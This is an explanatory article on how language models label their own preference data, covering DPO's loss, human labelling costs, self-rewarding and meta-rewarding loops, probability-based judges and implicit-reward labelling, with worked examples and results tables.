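# Model-generated preference labels: how models label their own training data, how hard and rare domain terms are chosen for labelling, and what goes wrong

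## What is a preference label, and why let a model write it?

A preference label records which of two answers to the same prompt is better. Developers of large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, use these labels late in training. By then the model has learned to continue text from a large amount of ordinary writing, and to answer questions as an assistant from written examples. Preference optimisation, the stage that uses the labels, makes answers like the better one more probable and answers like the worse one less probable. Developers use this stage because much of what people want from an answer has no formula. A program can check a sum, for example, but nobody has written one that checks whether a story is engaging.

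The unit of data is the preference pair, which consists of one prompt and two answers, one marked "chosen" and the other "rejected". "Chosen" means only that the answer is better than the other one. Lambert (2025) notes in the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that a model can still learn from the comparison when both answers are wrong. In the early years, the labeller who assigned these marks was always a person. It can also be another model or, in self-labelling, the model in training or a copy of it.

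### From a comparison to a loss

Training needs a number to minimise, and the route from a mark to a number runs through the Bradley–Terry model, a standard statistical model of comparisons. It assumes that every answer y to a prompt x has a hidden score, the reward r(x, y), and that the gap between two scores fixes how often a labeller prefers one answer to the other:

P(y₁ beats y₂) = exp r(x, y₁) / ( exp r(x, y₁) + exp r(x, y₂) ) = σ( r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂) )

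The logistic function σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^−z) turns any number into a probability. Equal scores give 50%, a lead of 1 gives 73% and a lead of 3 gives 95%. Under this model, the lower-scoring option sometimes wins, so a single label is evidence about the scores but doesn't prove which is higher.

In the older method, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers first fit a separate network, the reward model, to the labels. They then train the language model, called the policy at this stage, to write answers that the reward model scores highly. The training objective subtracts a penalty, weighted by a number β, for the distance between the policy's probabilities and those of the reference model, a frozen copy of the language model from before this stage. *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (Xiao, Wang and colleagues, 2024) counts four models in memory at once for RLHF,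 against two for the simpler method that has replaced it in many projects.

That method is direct preference optimisation, or DPO. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, showed that the policy can do without a separate reward model. Their argument begins with the penalised objective, which has a known best solution:

π(y|x) = π₀(y|x) · exp( r(x, y)/β ) / Z(x)

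Here π(y|x) is the probability that the policy gives to answer y, and π₀(y|x) is the probability under the reference model. Z(x) is a sum over every answer the model could possibly write, so nobody can compute it in practice. But taking logarithms and rearranging gives the reward in terms of the policy:

r(x, y) = β log( π(y|x) / π₀(y|x) ) + β log Z(x)

The troublesome term depends on the prompt alone. Both answers in a pair share a prompt, and the Bradley–Terry formula uses only the difference between their rewards, so Z(x) cancels. The policy's training target is then to make the recorded labels as probable as possible, which means minimising this quantity, averaged over all pairs:

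loss = −log σ( β log( π(y⁺|x) / π₀(y⁺|x) ) − β log( π(y⁻|x) / π₀(y⁻|x) ) )

The chosen answer is y⁺ and the rejected one is y⁻. An answer's probability is the product of the probabilities of its tokens (words or word fragments), each given the tokens before it. The logarithms are natural. A small β lets the policy move far from the reference model, and a large β keeps it close. The term β log(π/π₀) is an answer's implicit reward, a score that can also be used to produce labels. The margin is the difference between the two answers' implicit rewards.

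Suppose β = 0.1 and, partway through training, the log-ratio log(π/π₀) is +2 for the chosen answer and −1 for the rejected one. The policy is then about 7.4 times as likely as the reference model to give the chosen answer, and about 0.37 times as likely to give the rejected one. The implicit rewards are 0.2 and −0.1, so the margin is 0.3 and the loss is −log σ(0.3), or about 0.55. If the labeller had swapped the two labels, the margin would be −0.3 and the loss about 0.85.

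Flipping the label also changes how strongly the pair affects the policy. Each training step raises the log-probability of the chosen answer and lowers that of the rejected one, weighted by β·σ(−margin). This weight is 0.043 for the right label and 0.057 for the flipped one. The table also covers the start of training, when the policy and reference model are identical, and a pair on which the policy has become confident.

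| Margin under the right label | Loss, right label | Loss, flipped label | Weight, right label | Weight, flipped label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0.050 | 0.050 |
| 0.3 | 0.55 | 0.85 | 0.043 | 0.057 |
| 3 | 0.05 | 3.05 | 0.005 | 0.095 |

So once the policy ranks a pair correctly, a wrong label has a larger effect on the update than a right one, by a factor of e raised to the margin. That factor is 1.35 in the worked example and about 20 in the last row. Rafailov and colleagues found that the language model can degenerate without this weighting, but the weighting relies on the label being right when it contradicts the policy. For self-labelling, the more important case is when the policy already favours the worse answer and the labeller makes the same mistake. The loss and weight are then both small, so the training figures don't show the error.

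*When Data Is the Algorithm* (Djuhera, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025) checked the labels in five public DPO datasets by rescoring the answers with an independent reward model. In four of the datasets, the chosen answer scored higher in only 70–80% of pairs. The reward model was fairly small, so its disagreement with the other 20–30% of labels doesn't prove them wrong. Djuhera and colleagues then built a mixture without the pairs they judged misordered, redundant or badly posed, and it beat the best single dataset on key benchmarks with 30% fewer pairs. They applied several filters together, so the gain can't be attributed to better labels alone. Xiao and colleagues give a reason to expect that better labels account for some of it. In RLHF, a separate reward model can smooth out noisy labels, whereas DPO fits the policy directly to the pairs and overfits to the bad ones too.

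### Whose answers are in the pair

The loss does not specify who wrote the two answers. Preference data are on-policy when the answers come from the current policy, and off-policy when they come from an older or different model. In reinforcement learning, "on-policy" strictly means from the latest version of the policy, but Lambert observes that people who work with preference data use it more loosely, for answers from the same family of models.

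The distinction matters because DPO changes the probabilities of the specific answers in each pair, so a policy that would almost never have written either answer learns little about the mistakes it actually makes. In Rafailov and colleagues' standard procedure, the reference model writes the answers. For existing datasets whose source model was unavailable, they first trained the reference model on the chosen answers to bring it closer to the source model. Lambert reports research in favour of on-policy data but says the need for it is poorly documented.

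On-policy data also become outdated, because each round of training changes what the policy writes, and new answers need new labels. According to Lambert, Meta gathered the human preference data for Llama 2 in 14 stages. If a team wants to repeat the cycle weekly or hourly, the cost and speed of human labelling soon limit it.

### What a human label costs

Lambert estimates that a human preference label in 2026 costs a dollar or more, and sometimes over $10 per prompt, while a label from a model such as OpenAI's GPT-4o costs less than one cent. Human labels also take weeks to arrive. In his example, a small contract with a data vendor costs about $500,000 and runs for six weeks, and the buyer can expect to discard a larger share of the early batches than of the later ones.

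Much of the cost of human labels comes from paying annotators to read. *Fine-Tuning LLMs with Fine-Grained Human Feedback on Text Spans* (CH-Wang, Svegliato and colleagues, 2025) timed annotators as they compared two long answers to a demanding question about a document. Each comparison took 419 seconds on average, or eight to nine an hour. The annotators still often disagreed. On 100 items that they all judged, their Fleiss' kappa was 0.47, where 0 means chance-level agreement and 1 means perfect agreement.

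Having more people judge each pair helps. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) describes a dataset of 40,476 samples from the chip maker NVIDIA, judged by more than 6,400 annotators in 77 countries and regions, with three to five annotators per pair. The team kept the three judgements that lay closest together and dropped any pair on which even those three diverged widely. Agreement reached 0.89 on a weighted form of Cohen's kappa, which penalises large disagreements most. That figure is partly due to the discarding, and each remaining label required at least three paid readings.

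Human labelling is scarcest in specialist fields. The science subset of HelpSteer3-Preference was limited to annotators with a relevant degree, and the code subset to people with work experience in software engineering. Recruiters now advertise $400 an hour for attorneys to teach and grade models, according to PYMNTS's *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models* (2026). At the pace CH-Wang and colleagues measured, one comparison by such a lawyer would cost about $47, and having three lawyers judge the same pair would cost about $140. Most specialists earn less. On 4 December 2026, live data from a job board, AITraining.jobs' *The AI Training Rate Card*, showed platforms' median advertised rates in law, medicine and finance ranging from $24 to $300 an hour. Each new field also needs its own labelling budget. Human preference data scale poorly across domains, according to Liu, Fang and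 colleagues' *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025), which has the same title as the survey cited earlier.

Human data labelling is expensive even compared with computing. Zhu and Kang, in *Human Data is (Probably) More Expensive Than Compute for Training Frontier LLMs*, estimated that spending on data labelling in 2024 was about 3.1 times the computing cost of the year's leading models. The true ratio is probably lower, because the estimate compares the labelling companies' whole revenue with the cost of the final training runs alone, leaving out failed runs, research and hardware purchases. They also give the example of SkyRL-SQL, a project that spent $360 on computing to train a model that writes database queries. Its 600 expert annotations would have cost $60,000 at an assumed $100 each.

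Paid annotators cannot reliably label every answer. When an answer goes beyond what they know, they can judge only how convincing it looks, and the label records that impression. Using a model instead does not necessarily solve this. Wang and colleagues knew of no evidence on how well a model acting as a specialist compares with a real one, and they noted that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI were all still hiring human specialists despite owning the strongest models.

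Model labels can cost far less than human ones, but the gap is much smaller when an expensive model reasons at length. There are good figures for a simpler task than preference labelling, sorting texts into categories. In *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?* (2026), a study of hate speech on TikTok, a human label cost $0.083 and one from OpenAI's GPT-5.2 about $0.001. *Annotation Quality in Aspect-Based Sentiment Analysis* (2026) reports that three crowdworkers together cost about £0.41 per example, while a model on the researchers' own machines cost at most $0.0025. GPT-5.2 Pro, an expensive commercial model, would cost about $0.36 per example if it used 10,000 tokens on each.

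Crowdsourced labels can also cost more than their listed price. *Who is the Pronoun Pro?* (2026) reports a nominal price of $40.98 per 100 examples, but 100 usable examples cost $93.33 because the researchers also had to pay unreliable workers whose responses they dropped. Some companies collect labels from their own users instead. ChatGPT sometimes shows two answers and asks which is better, and *Users as Annotators* (2025) proposes a statistical model that estimates how attentive each user was, so that developers can filter out careless clicks.

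### From pseudo-labels to AI feedback

Models have long been used to label training data for classification. A researcher with few labelled examples trains a classifier on them, runs it on a larger unlabelled collection, and trains again on its confident guesses, called pseudo-labels, as though they were true. The TikTok study used a later variant of this method, in which a large outside model supplied the guesses and a classifier learned from them.

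Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, introduced pseudo-labels for preference data in 2022 with a method called Constitutional AI. People write a list of principles, which Anthropic calls a constitution, instead of judging every pair of answers. As Lambert describes the labelling step, a feedback model receives a prompt, two answers marked (A) and (B), and principles from the list, such as a question about whether the answer encourages violence, and picks the answer that better fits the principles. With early models, developers took the more probable of the tokens A and B as the choice. Current models usually write out their reasoning first.

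The same paper introduced the name reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF) for the wider practice, and *RLAIF vs. RLHF* (2023) compared it with human feedback. According to Lambert, prompted models became usable judges with the step from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023. He credits UltraFeedback, a dataset labelled by GPT-4 and released that October, with starting the spread of DPO.

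Lambert also offers a rule of thumb that human labels are noisy but have little bias, while model labels have little noise but more bias. Combining labels from several people tends to cancel out their mistakes if they err independently, but combining labels from copies of one model doesn't remove the bias they share. The policy then learns that bias from every pair in which it appears.

### Who can write the label

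A stronger outside model is the most common choice. In *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025), the labelling models received almost the same guideline as the human annotators, along with up to eight labelled pairs as examples, and the team replaced the weaker labellers as better open models appeared. An outside labeller brings in knowledge that the policy lacks, but it also limits what the data can teach. Wang and colleagues point out that GPT-4 scored 86.0% on RewardBench, a test of preference judgements, well behind the best reward models trained on good human labels. They add that OpenAI's terms of use can restrict companies' commercial use of data labelled by its models. A laboratory that already has the strongest model also has no stronger model to use as a labeller.

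A sibling of the policy, such as an earlier checkpoint or a model from the same family with extra training as a grader, avoids some of these obstacles. Its owner controls it, pays only for the hardware to run it, and doesn't have to send private data elsewhere. But siblings have learned from much the same text, so a fact missing from one is likely to be missing from the other.

In self-labelling, the policy labels its own answers. This is the main subject from here on, including the self-rewarding loop, in which a model repeatedly writes answers, grades them and trains on the grades. New answers get labels at once, in any quantity, and the labeller can improve along with the policy. But self-labelling adds no new information from outside, so it depends on a premise that Lambert gives for preference data in general, that people and models find it easier to tell a good answer from a bad one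 than to write a good one. If this holds for the policy on a given subject, training on its labels can bring its usual answers closer to its best ones. The policy may be unable to either recognise or write a good answer about a specialist term that it has never properly learned.

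## How does a model judge its own answers?

The most direct way to get a preference label from a model is to ask for one. A developer writes a prompt that contains a question, an answer and a marking scheme, and the model replies with a grade. Researchers call a model in this role a judge. Other judge prompts show two answers and ask which is better. Because grading is a text task, the model being trained can also grade answers it has just written.

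Yuan, Pang and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Rewarding Language Models*, built a complete training loop on this idea. Their model, Meta's Llama 2 70B, is long out of date, but later work mostly modifies their loop or compares against it. *Reinforcement Learning with Comparative Evidence for Social Intelligence* (2026) still uses their method of judging one answer at a time as a baseline, though with a frozen copy of the model as the judge.

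### The self-rewarding loop

The loop starts from human data. Yuan and colleagues took 3,200 top-ranked answers from Open Assistant, a public collection of conversations written by volunteers, and trained the base model to imitate them. They also trained it to grade answers, using a second seed set. Open Assistant contains human rankings of several answers to the same prompt but no scores or written reasons, so they had a model write these. They kept only the evaluations whose scores put the answers in the same order as the human rankings. They also removed some of the examples with the most common score, 4 out of 5, which left 1,630 grading examples.

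After this preparation, each round has five steps:

1. A model writes new prompts, with eight existing prompts as examples. To save time, the main experiments used a separate fixed model for this, Llama 2-Chat 70B. In a small check with 30 sets of examples, the models in training also wrote new prompts every time, although the later versions tended to carry on and answer them.
2. The policy writes four answers to each prompt, with some randomness in the sampling so that they differ.
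3. The same policy grades each answer three times on a scale from 0 to 5. The average is the answer's score.
4. The answer with the highest score becomes the chosen one and the answer with the lowest score the rejected one. If these two scores are equal, the pipeline discards the pair.
5. DPO trains the policy on the pairs, and the resulting model begins the next round.

The first round produced 3,964 pairs and the second 6,942. The rejected answers were essential. When the team instead added 11,254 perfect-scoring answers to the examples the model was trained to imitate, the resulting model did no better than one trained on the seed answers alone (29% wins against 30%). The loop also relied on an outside model, Anthropic's Claude 2, to compare successive checkpoints and decide when to stop each training run.

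### The judge prompt and its scale

The model follows a judge prompt that scores each answer out of five by adding up points. An answer earns one point for being relevant, another for covering a substantial part of the question, and a third for answering its basic elements in a useful way. The fourth point requires a direct, comprehensive and well-organised answer written from an AI assistant's perspective. The fifth is for an answer that fits the question perfectly and reflects expert knowledge. The model writes a justification of up to 100 words and then gives the total. None of the five points is explicitly for being correct, so a model that hasn't learned a specialist term could give full marks to a fluent but wrong definition of it.

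The wording of the prompt made a large difference. Yuan and colleagues first tried an older prompt that described five levels of quality and asked the judge to pick one. With that prompt, a model without any grading examples agreed with the human ranking on 26.6% of pairs, while the same model reached 65.1% with the additive prompt. Guessing would give about 50%, so many of the older prompt's misses were probably ties, but its scores also correlated slightly negatively with the human rankings (−0.18). The team thinks the additive prompt worked better because it breaks the task into smaller questions, while the older one requires a single overall choice.

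A scale with few levels produces ties, where a judge gives two answers the same score. *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* (2025) found that ties largely explain why single discrete scores are less accurate than averages over a judge's possible scores. When a discrete method did not produce a tie, it was about as accurate as the average. Moving from 9 levels to 99 removed most of the ties for most scoring methods. But a finer scale can make a model's scores less like human ones. *Grading Scale Impact on LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) compared scales of 0–5, 0–10 and 0–100, and found that overall agreement between people and models was strongest on 0–5 and weakest on 0–10.

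Repeated grading partly solves this problem, because the average of three whole-number grades from 0 to 5 can take 16 values instead of six. The average also preserves some of the judge's uncertainty. *TrustJudge* (2025) points out that two answers can have the same most likely score even when the judge is almost certain about one and undecided about the other.

### An example with four answers

Suppose the prompt asks what "force majeure" means in a shipping contract, and the policy writes and grades these four answers:

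| Answer | Length (characters) | Three grades | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2,400 | 5, 4, 5 | 4.67 |
| B | 900 | 4, 5, 4 | 4.33 |
| C | 600 | 3, 2, 3 | 2.67 |
| D | 1,500 | 2, 3, 3 | 2.67 |

Answer A has the highest score, so it becomes the chosen answer. C and D tie for the lowest, and the pipeline can pick one of them at random as the rejected answer. If it picks C, the preference pair is A over C, and B and D go unused. On the first grade alone, C would have seemed a full point better than D, but the other two grades show that this lead was due to chance.

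If all four answers had scored 4, there would be no pair. When Yuan and colleagues left out the grading examples, the model gave most answers a 4, so the same number of prompts yielded 541 usable pairs in the first round instead of 3,964.

DPO uses only which answer scored higher, not by how much. The two answers here differ by two points, but at the start of training, a pair that differs by a third of a point counts just as much, and a single grade can create a gap that small.

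### What the loop gained

Yuan and colleagues count the model trained on the seed data as iteration 1, so iterations 2 and 3 result from self-labelling. The win rate in the table comes from AlpacaEval 2.0, a benchmark in which GPT-4 compares a model's answers to 805 prompts with GPT-4 Turbo's answers. GSM8K is a set of school-level maths word problems. MT-Bench is a set of conversations that GPT-4 marks out of 10.

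| | Iteration 1 | Iteration 2 | Iteration 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval 2.0 win rate | 9.94% | 15.38% | 20.44% |
| Agreement with human rankings (pairs) | 78.7% | 80.4% | 81.7% |
| Average answer length (characters) | 1,092 | 1,552 | 2,552 |
| GSM8K accuracy | 60.3% | 59.3% | 57.7% |
| MT-Bench: maths, code and reasoning | 3.83 | 4.05 | 4.17 |
| MT-Bench: other subjects | 8.55 | 8.79 | 9.10 |

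The win rate doubled in two rounds. In a blind comparison on 50 prompts, the researchers also preferred the later models by growing margins. But the answers became 2.3 times as long, and evaluators tend to rate longer answers more highly, so some of the gain may come from length. Yuan and colleagues acknowledge this but do not estimate how much of the gain it explains.

The evidence that the model became a better judge is weaker. Two rounds of self-labelling raised its agreement with human rankings by three points, but the test set had only 541 examples, so a change of one or two points can be chance. Training on the seed grading examples had already raised agreement from 65.1% to 78.7%, so most of the judge's skill came from human rankings.

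Accuracy fell on GSM8K, a maths benchmark, and answers to AlpacaEval's maths and logic questions did not improve. Yuan and colleagues conclude that the method mainly helps a model make better use of what it already knows. They also note that the seed prompts contained little reasoning, which may partly explain the results.

### Judging the judgements

In the original loop, DPO trains the model to write better answers, and any improvement in its grading is a side effect. *Meta-Rewarding Language Models* (Wu, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) added direct training for the judge. The model takes on a third role, the meta-judge, which compares two of the model's own judgements of the same answer and decides which applies the marking scheme more accurately.

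The experiment started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a much smaller model, and ran for four rounds of 5,000 prompts each. The model wrote seven answers to every prompt and graded each one 11 times, giving up to 385,000 judgements per round. For each prompt, the pipeline selected the answer whose 11 scores varied most, because that was where the judge was least certain. The meta-judge compared the judgements of that answer two at a time, in both orders. The pipeline then fitted the Bradley–Terry formula to the results to rate each judgement, and the highest- and lowest-rated judgements became a preference pair. In the first two rounds, DPO training used both these pairs and the usual pairs of answers.

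Wu and colleagues also changed how the pipeline selects pairs, to stop answers from growing longer. A parameter ρ between 0 and 1 sets how close two scores must be to count as similar. The shortest answer with a score near the top is chosen, and the longest answer with a score near the bottom is rejected. In the example above, the scores span two points, so with ρ = 0.4 any answer within 0.8 of the top or bottom score qualifies. A and B are both near the top, and B is shorter, so B is chosen. C and D are both at the bottom, and D is longer, so D is rejected. This pair teaches the policy to prefer a 900-character answer to a 1,500-character one, whereas the original rule would have taught it to prefer the 2,400-character answer to a shorter one.

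On a length-corrected version of AlpacaEval, the win rate rose from 22.9% to 39.4%, while answers stayed at around 2,000 characters. The same loop with length control but no meta-judge reached 35.5%, so the meta-judge accounts for about four of the 16.5 points. On Arena-Hard, a benchmark of harder questions, the final scores were 29.1% with the meta-judge and 27.3% without it, and the margins of error overlap.

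The judge itself didn't improve much. Its agreement with human rankings rose from 63.2% before the loop to 66.6% after the second round, then fell to 63.0% by the end. The preprint of *Meta-Rewarding Language Models* (2024) suggests that the model's own answers had drifted from the human-written answers in the test. But the advantage of meta-judging also disappeared on pairs of model-written answers that each judge had selected for itself, where GPT-4 agreed with the final judge 64.5% of the time with meta-judging and 64.4% without it.

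The meta-judge developed a bias towards higher scores. It chose the judgement with the higher score 63% of the time in the first round and 98% in the second. Its choices therefore trained the judge to give higher scores. The average rose from 4.1 to more than 4.7 out of 5, which left little room to distinguish good answers from very good ones. *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026), a survey, still lists poorly calibrated judges among the weaknesses of self-rewarding methods. Wu and colleagues suggest that a more detailed scoring system or direct comparisons between answers might help.

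### Judging one step at a time

Comparisons are especially useful in mathematics, where a long solution can go wrong in a single line and one score for the whole solution doesn't show where. *Process-based Self-Rewarding Language Models* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) measured how well GPT-4o's judgements of maths solutions agreed with human ones. Agreement was 0.32 when GPT-4o scored whole solutions and 0.88 when it compared two possible next steps. The second test used both a smaller unit and a direct comparison, so the results don't show which helped more.

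In this method, the model builds a solution step by step. At each point it proposes six possible next steps and compares them with one another. A step's score is the number of the other five that it beats. The model adds the best step to the solution, and that step also forms a preference pair with the worst one, with the best as chosen and the worst as rejected. If all six tie, the model goes back one step and tries again. DPO then works as before, except that the prompt for each pair consists of the problem and all the earlier steps.

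Zhang and colleagues tested this against the original loop on two sizes of Qwen2.5-Math, a mathematics model. The figures are average accuracy on six maths benchmarks before and after three rounds of self-labelling.

| Model | Whole-answer scores | Step comparisons |
|---|---|---|
| 7B | 51.9% → 53.1% | 51.3% → 55.7% |
| 72B | 57.1% → 55.8% | 55.9% → 60.6% |

These averages give small benchmarks as much weight as large ones. Two of the six are math competitions, AIME 2024 with 30 problems and AMC 2023 with 40. Eight more correct answers on these two account for about four-fifths of the 72B model's gain from step comparisons. On MATH, a much larger benchmark, that model improved by only one point. The decline under whole-answer scoring also comes mostly from three competition problems. The 7B model's results are firmer evidence, because its MATH accuracy rose by 3.8 points with step comparisons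 and 1.2 points with whole-answer scores.

This version also relied heavily on outside labellers. Zhang and colleagues first trained a separate model on PRM800K, a dataset of human labels for individual reasoning steps. They used this model to select pairs of steps, and OpenAI's o1 to write judgements of them. The seed set kept only the pairs on which the two models agreed and o1 gave the same verdict whichever step came first. Training the 7B model on about 4,200 of these examples, along with worked solutions, raised its accuracy as a judge from 57.2% to 92.8%. After three rounds of self-labelling, its accuracy was 92.2%. As with Yuan and colleagues' model, most of its ability to judge came from the seed data.

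The judge's bias toward length may have persisted as a bias toward longer steps. On MATH, the 72B model's solutions fell from an average of 8.4 steps to 5.5, but each step became more than 50% longer. Zhang and colleagues partly attribute this to the model's preferences when judging.

### Keeping the two answers apart

Even a good judge needs answers that differ in quality. As the model being trained improves, its worst answers improve along with its best ones, so the preference pairs become less informative. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025) measured this in *Temporal Self-Rewarding Language Models*. They ran the ordinary self-rewarding loop on Llama 3.1 8B for four rounds and had GPT-4o-mini score the chosen and rejected answers. The gap between their scores shrank to a ninth of its original size.

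The DPO update shows why this matters. For each pair, the weight β · σ(−margin) multiplies the difference between two directions:

∇ log π(y⁺|x) − ∇ log π(y⁻|x)

Each ∇ term is the direction in which to move the parameters to make that answer more probable. If the two answers are almost the same, the two directions are too, and their difference is close to zero. Wang and colleagues show that the length of this difference is at most C · ‖h⁺ − h⁻‖, where h⁺ and h⁻ are the vectors that represent the two answers inside the network and C is a finite number that depends on the pair. As long as C stays bounded, the update shrinks to zero as the two representations converge. In their experiment, the representations had moved closer together but were not identical, and the ordinary loop was still improving, with AlpacaEval win rates of 11.0%, 15.7%, 17.1% and 19.7% over the four rounds.

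One remedy is to take the chosen and rejected answers from different versions of the model. In each round, the current policy and the initial seed-trained model write seven answers each, and the current policy scores all 14. The current policy's own best answer becomes the chosen one, and the lowest-scoring of the 14 becomes the rejected one. DPO on these pairs produces a temporary "future" model, which writes seven more answers. If the current policy scores one of these above its own best answer, the new answer becomes the chosen one instead. The current policy then trains on the revised pairs, and the pipeline discards the temporary model.

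Each round of Wang and colleagues' method includes two training runs, so they compared two rounds of it with four of the original. On Llama 3.1 8B, their method had a win rate of 29.4%, compared with 19.7% for the original. The gap was larger on Qwen2.5 7B (35.9% compared with 18.1%) but almost disappeared on Llama 3.1 70B (33.7% compared with 32.9%). Most of the benefit came from the old rejected answers. Without the future model, the 8B model still reached 29.1% after four rounds, although the future model added about two points to the length-corrected win rate.

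Using old answers has a possible drawback because they are off-policy and, as training continues, increasingly contain mistakes the policy no longer makes. The method limits this by using the current policy's worst answer whenever that answer scores lower than the old ones.

A wider gap also doesn't correct a judge that ranks the answers wrongly. When Wang and colleagues replaced the self-judge with Auto-J 13B, an outside model built for grading, both the original loop and their own improved considerably. The smaller Auto-J 6B did about as well as the self-judge. In *Understanding and Mitigating the Fragility of Self-Rewarding Optimization*, Zhu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) found that the loop improves a policy only while the policy's scores for its own answers agree closely enough with an oracle's, and can otherwise collapse.

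## How can labels be read from a model's probabilities or its agreement with itself?

A written score leaves out much of what a judge has computed. Before a language model writes a token, it gives every token in its vocabulary a number, called a logit, and converts these numbers into probabilities. A pipeline can read labels from these probabilities, which removes most ties and makes a written verdict unnecessary. It can also base labels on how often several answers to the same question agree, without using the model's judgment of each answer.

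### The probability of "yes"

The method closest to a written judgement is to ask a yes-or-no question and read the probability of "yes". Garg, Singh and colleagues (2025), in *IPO*, call this Implicit Preference Optimization. The prompt contains a question, an answer and an instruction such as to check whether the code is correct. The pipeline looks only at the first token of the reply and computes

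score(x, y) = p(yes) / ( p(yes) + p(no) )

The division removes the probability the model gave to other openings. In one of the paper's examples, both answers are short Fibonacci programs, but one has an extra line that returns 2 where the right value is 1. The correct program scores 0.67 and the faulty one 0.35. For training, the policy writes four answers to each prompt, and the highest- and lowest-scoring ones form the preference pair.

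Garg and colleagues used RewardBench to compare this score with the written 0–5 score from Yuan and colleagues' loop. The table shows how often each method scored the better answer higher.

| Model | Probability of "yes" | Written score |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct | 71.5% | 24.4% |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 69.1% | 31.9% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 77.7% | 49.8% |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct | 78.1% | 17.4% |

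Garg and colleagues report that ties were common, and ties probably account for most of the written scores' misses. In those cases, a self-rewarding loop would lose data rather than mislabel it.

The probability of "yes" depends heavily on the wording of the question. Garg and colleagues wrote separate questions for chat, code, maths and safety. When they used a question from the wrong category, the average accuracy of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct fell from 77.7% to 58.4%, and its accuracy on maths fell from 56.2% to 21.5%. Probabilities rarely tie, so 21.5% means that the model usually preferred the worse answer. Models specialised in maths also did worse than their general-purpose counterparts. Garg and colleagues suspect that maths training favours long reasoning over one-word replies.

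They then trained two models on 4,000 prompts from UltraFeedback. For Mistral-7B-Instruct, the mean of five benchmark scores rose from 50.8 to 54.4. (The paper prints a starting mean of 53.5, which doesn't match its five scores.) Labels from an 8B reward model gave 53.1, and written self-scores gave 48.0. For a 1B Llama model, the mean rose from 7.8 to 13.2, compared with 14.9 with the reward model. Each figure comes from a single training run and 500 questions per benchmark, so the difference between 54.4 and 53.1 could be due to chance.

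### Self-evaluated factuality

The same technique can score truth alone. In *Self-Alignment for Factuality*, Zhang, Peng and colleagues (2024) showed the model a question and a proposed answer, with the options "A. True" and "B. False". The score was the probability the model gave to "A", written p(True). A long answer usually mixes true and false statements, so they had GPT-3.5 split it into single claims and write a question for each one. The model being trained then scored each claim itself, and the average p(True) became the answer's score.

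The models, Meta's first two 7B Llama models, were overconfident. Zhang and colleagues corrected this with extra training on about 82,000 prompts with known answers. They sampled the model's own answers to these prompts and trained it to reply "A" or "B" depending on whether each answer was correct. In a biography-writing test, 40.5% of the original Llama 2 model's claims were correct. DPO on p(True) labels raised this to 42.7% without the extra training and 46.5% with it. Labels based on agreement between samples also gave 42.7%, so self-evaluation beat agreement only after the extra training.

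The model was much worse at evaluating answers to specialist questions. Zhang and colleagues measured how often it gave a correct answer a higher p(True) than a randomly chosen wrong one. On everyday questions, it did so 80% of the time before the extra training and 85% after. On questions from medical licensing exams, it did so 53% of the time before and 60% after, where guessing gives 50%. Without the extra training, the model's preference labels in medicine would therefore have been close to random. Newer and larger models may do better, since earlier research found that self-evaluation improves with size.

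### The implicit reward as a labeller

A model that has already gone through DPO can score answers without being asked any question. Its implicit reward, β log(π/π₀), measures how much more probable an answer has become since the reference model. If the earlier training taught the policy to favour helpful answers, then helpful new answers should also have gained probability. Putting two implicit rewards into the Bradley–Terry formula gives a label:

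P(y₁ beats y₂) = σ( β log( π(y₁|x) / π₀(y₁|x) ) − β log( π(y₂|x) / π₀(y₂|x) ) )

The pipeline marks y₁ as chosen if the result is above 0.5, and y₂ otherwise.

Suppose β = 0.1 and the two models give a long answer and a short answer these log-probabilities:

| Answer | Policy | Reference model | Log-ratio | Implicit reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long | −120 | −126 | 6 | 0.6 |
| Short | −95 | −97 | 2 | 0.2 |

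The long answer wins with probability σ(0.4), or 60%, although the policy is far less likely to write it. Each extra token multiplies an answer's probability by a number below 1, so short answers tend to have higher raw probabilities. Subtracting the reference model's log-probability removes much of this effect.

The formula can only distinguish between answers once the policy differs from the reference model. If the two are identical, every implicit reward is zero and every pair comes out at 50%. *Spread Preference Annotation* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2025), first called SELFEE, therefore began with a round of DPO on 2,000 seed labels, 3.3% of the UltraFeedback dataset. In three further rounds, with 8,000, 20,000 and 30,000 new prompts, the model wrote two answers to each prompt and labelled the pairs with the formula. The denominator was always computed with the model from before any preference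 training.

The experiments used Mistral 7B. Kim and colleagues repeated them with two other labellers, a prompted judge and an outside reward model called PairRM. The table gives win rates on AlpacaEval 2.0.

| Labels used | Length-corrected win rate | Raw win rate |
|---|---|---|
| Seed labels only | 9.0% | 7.7% |
| Seed labels, then prompted judge | 9.3% | 9.2% |
| Seed labels, then PairRM | 11.9% | 9.5% |
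| Seed labels, then implicit reward | 15.4% | 21.1% |

The implicit-reward figures come from training that also adjusted for doubtful labels. In each round, the pipeline found the 10% of pairs with the least certain labels and trained on them as though each label had a 10% chance of being wrong. It estimated certainty by exaggerating the difference between the current policy's logits and the reference model's, to imitate a more strongly trained policy. Without this adjustment, the win rates were still 14.4% and 19.9%, so the labels themselves account for most of the gain.

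Kim and colleagues think PairRM fell behind because it stayed fixed while the policy's answers moved away from the data PairRM had learned from. The implicit reward changes with the policy. The results support this explanation, since the two methods were close after the first round and separated in the second. But PairRM did about as well on MT-Bench (6.98 against 6.94), and there are reasons for some caution about the implicit reward's advantage on AlpacaEval. Kim and colleagues describe the seed labels as human, but UltraFeedback's labels come from GPT-4, which is also AlpacaEval's judge, so the loop may partly have spread GPT-4's preferences. Length also affects the scores. On Llama-3-8B-Instruct, the raw win rate was nine points higher than with seed labels alone, but the length-corrected rate was less than one point higher.

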